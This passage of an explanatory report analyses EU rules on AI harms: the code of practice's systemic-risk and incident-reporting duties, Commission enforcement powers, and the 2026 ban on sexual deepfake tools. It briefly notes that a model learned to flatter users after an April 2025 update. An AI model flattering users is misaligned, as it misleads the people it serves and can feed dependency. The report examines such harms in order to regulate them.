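Developers must also consider other kinds of risk. The code's examples include "public mental health" and non-consensual intimate images, but developers don't have to conclude that these are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. People made sexual deepfakes with free software in 2017 and grew attached to Replika when its model was far weaker than today's, so a developer could argue that neither harm depends on advanced capabilities. But the code treats a model's number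 of users as a possible source of risk, so a company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to include mental health.

The experts who led the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, favour the narrower reading. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to make clear that these duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of AI. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have them. They also complained that in the Commission's AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and asked for a foresight unit.

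The reporting rules cover more ordinary harm. A signatory that learns or reasonably suspects that its model led to someone's death must send the authorities a first report within 10 days. For serious harm to physical or mental health, the limit is 15 days. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. But the reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that doesn't look for such cases will have few to report.

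Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn. It will normally try discussions with the company first. xAI released Grok's photo editor before these powers took effect. The company had signed the code's safety chapter a few months earlier, in the summer of 2025, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

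### European rules outside the code

| Harm | In the code of practice | Other rules that apply in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | An example that developers must consider | A ban, since December 2 |
| ELIZA effect | Not named | Chatbots must make clear that they are AI |
| Companion dependency | Only as part of public mental health | A ban on some manipulation and exploitation |
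| Sycophancy | Not named | The same ban |

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to make clear that a chatbot is AI, but this addresses only part of the ELIZA effect. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy to talk to it.

The ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Either might apply to a companion app designed to keep lonely teenagers talking. They fit OpenAI's April 2025 update less well, because the company can argue that its model learned to flatter without anyone intending it.

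The Act also contains a broader duty to identify reasonably foreseeable risks and misuse, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Ordinary chatbots and companion apps mostly fall outside that category. The duty does not apply yet, because lawmakers postponed it to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

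Sexual deepfakes are now subject to by far the strongest rule. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a developer may not offer a system designed to make them. Nor may it offer one for which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless it has adequate safeguards and corrects misuse that it observes or others report. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

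The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which added the ban, requires safeguards to "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the making of such images. A developer could hardly demonstrate this without testing. The regulation's introduction also mentions red teaming as a legitimate reason to have a system produce child sexual abuse material, where national law allows that defence. Without that defence, testers could be committing the crime they are trying to prevent.

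The ban would cover the classmate's nude image, but not everything that Grok's users did in January. It applies only to realistic pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Partly nude pictures that show neither are exempt, so a tool could still put a stranger in a bikini without breaking this rule. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included many such pictures in its count of three million.

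Enforcement is also uneven. In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).
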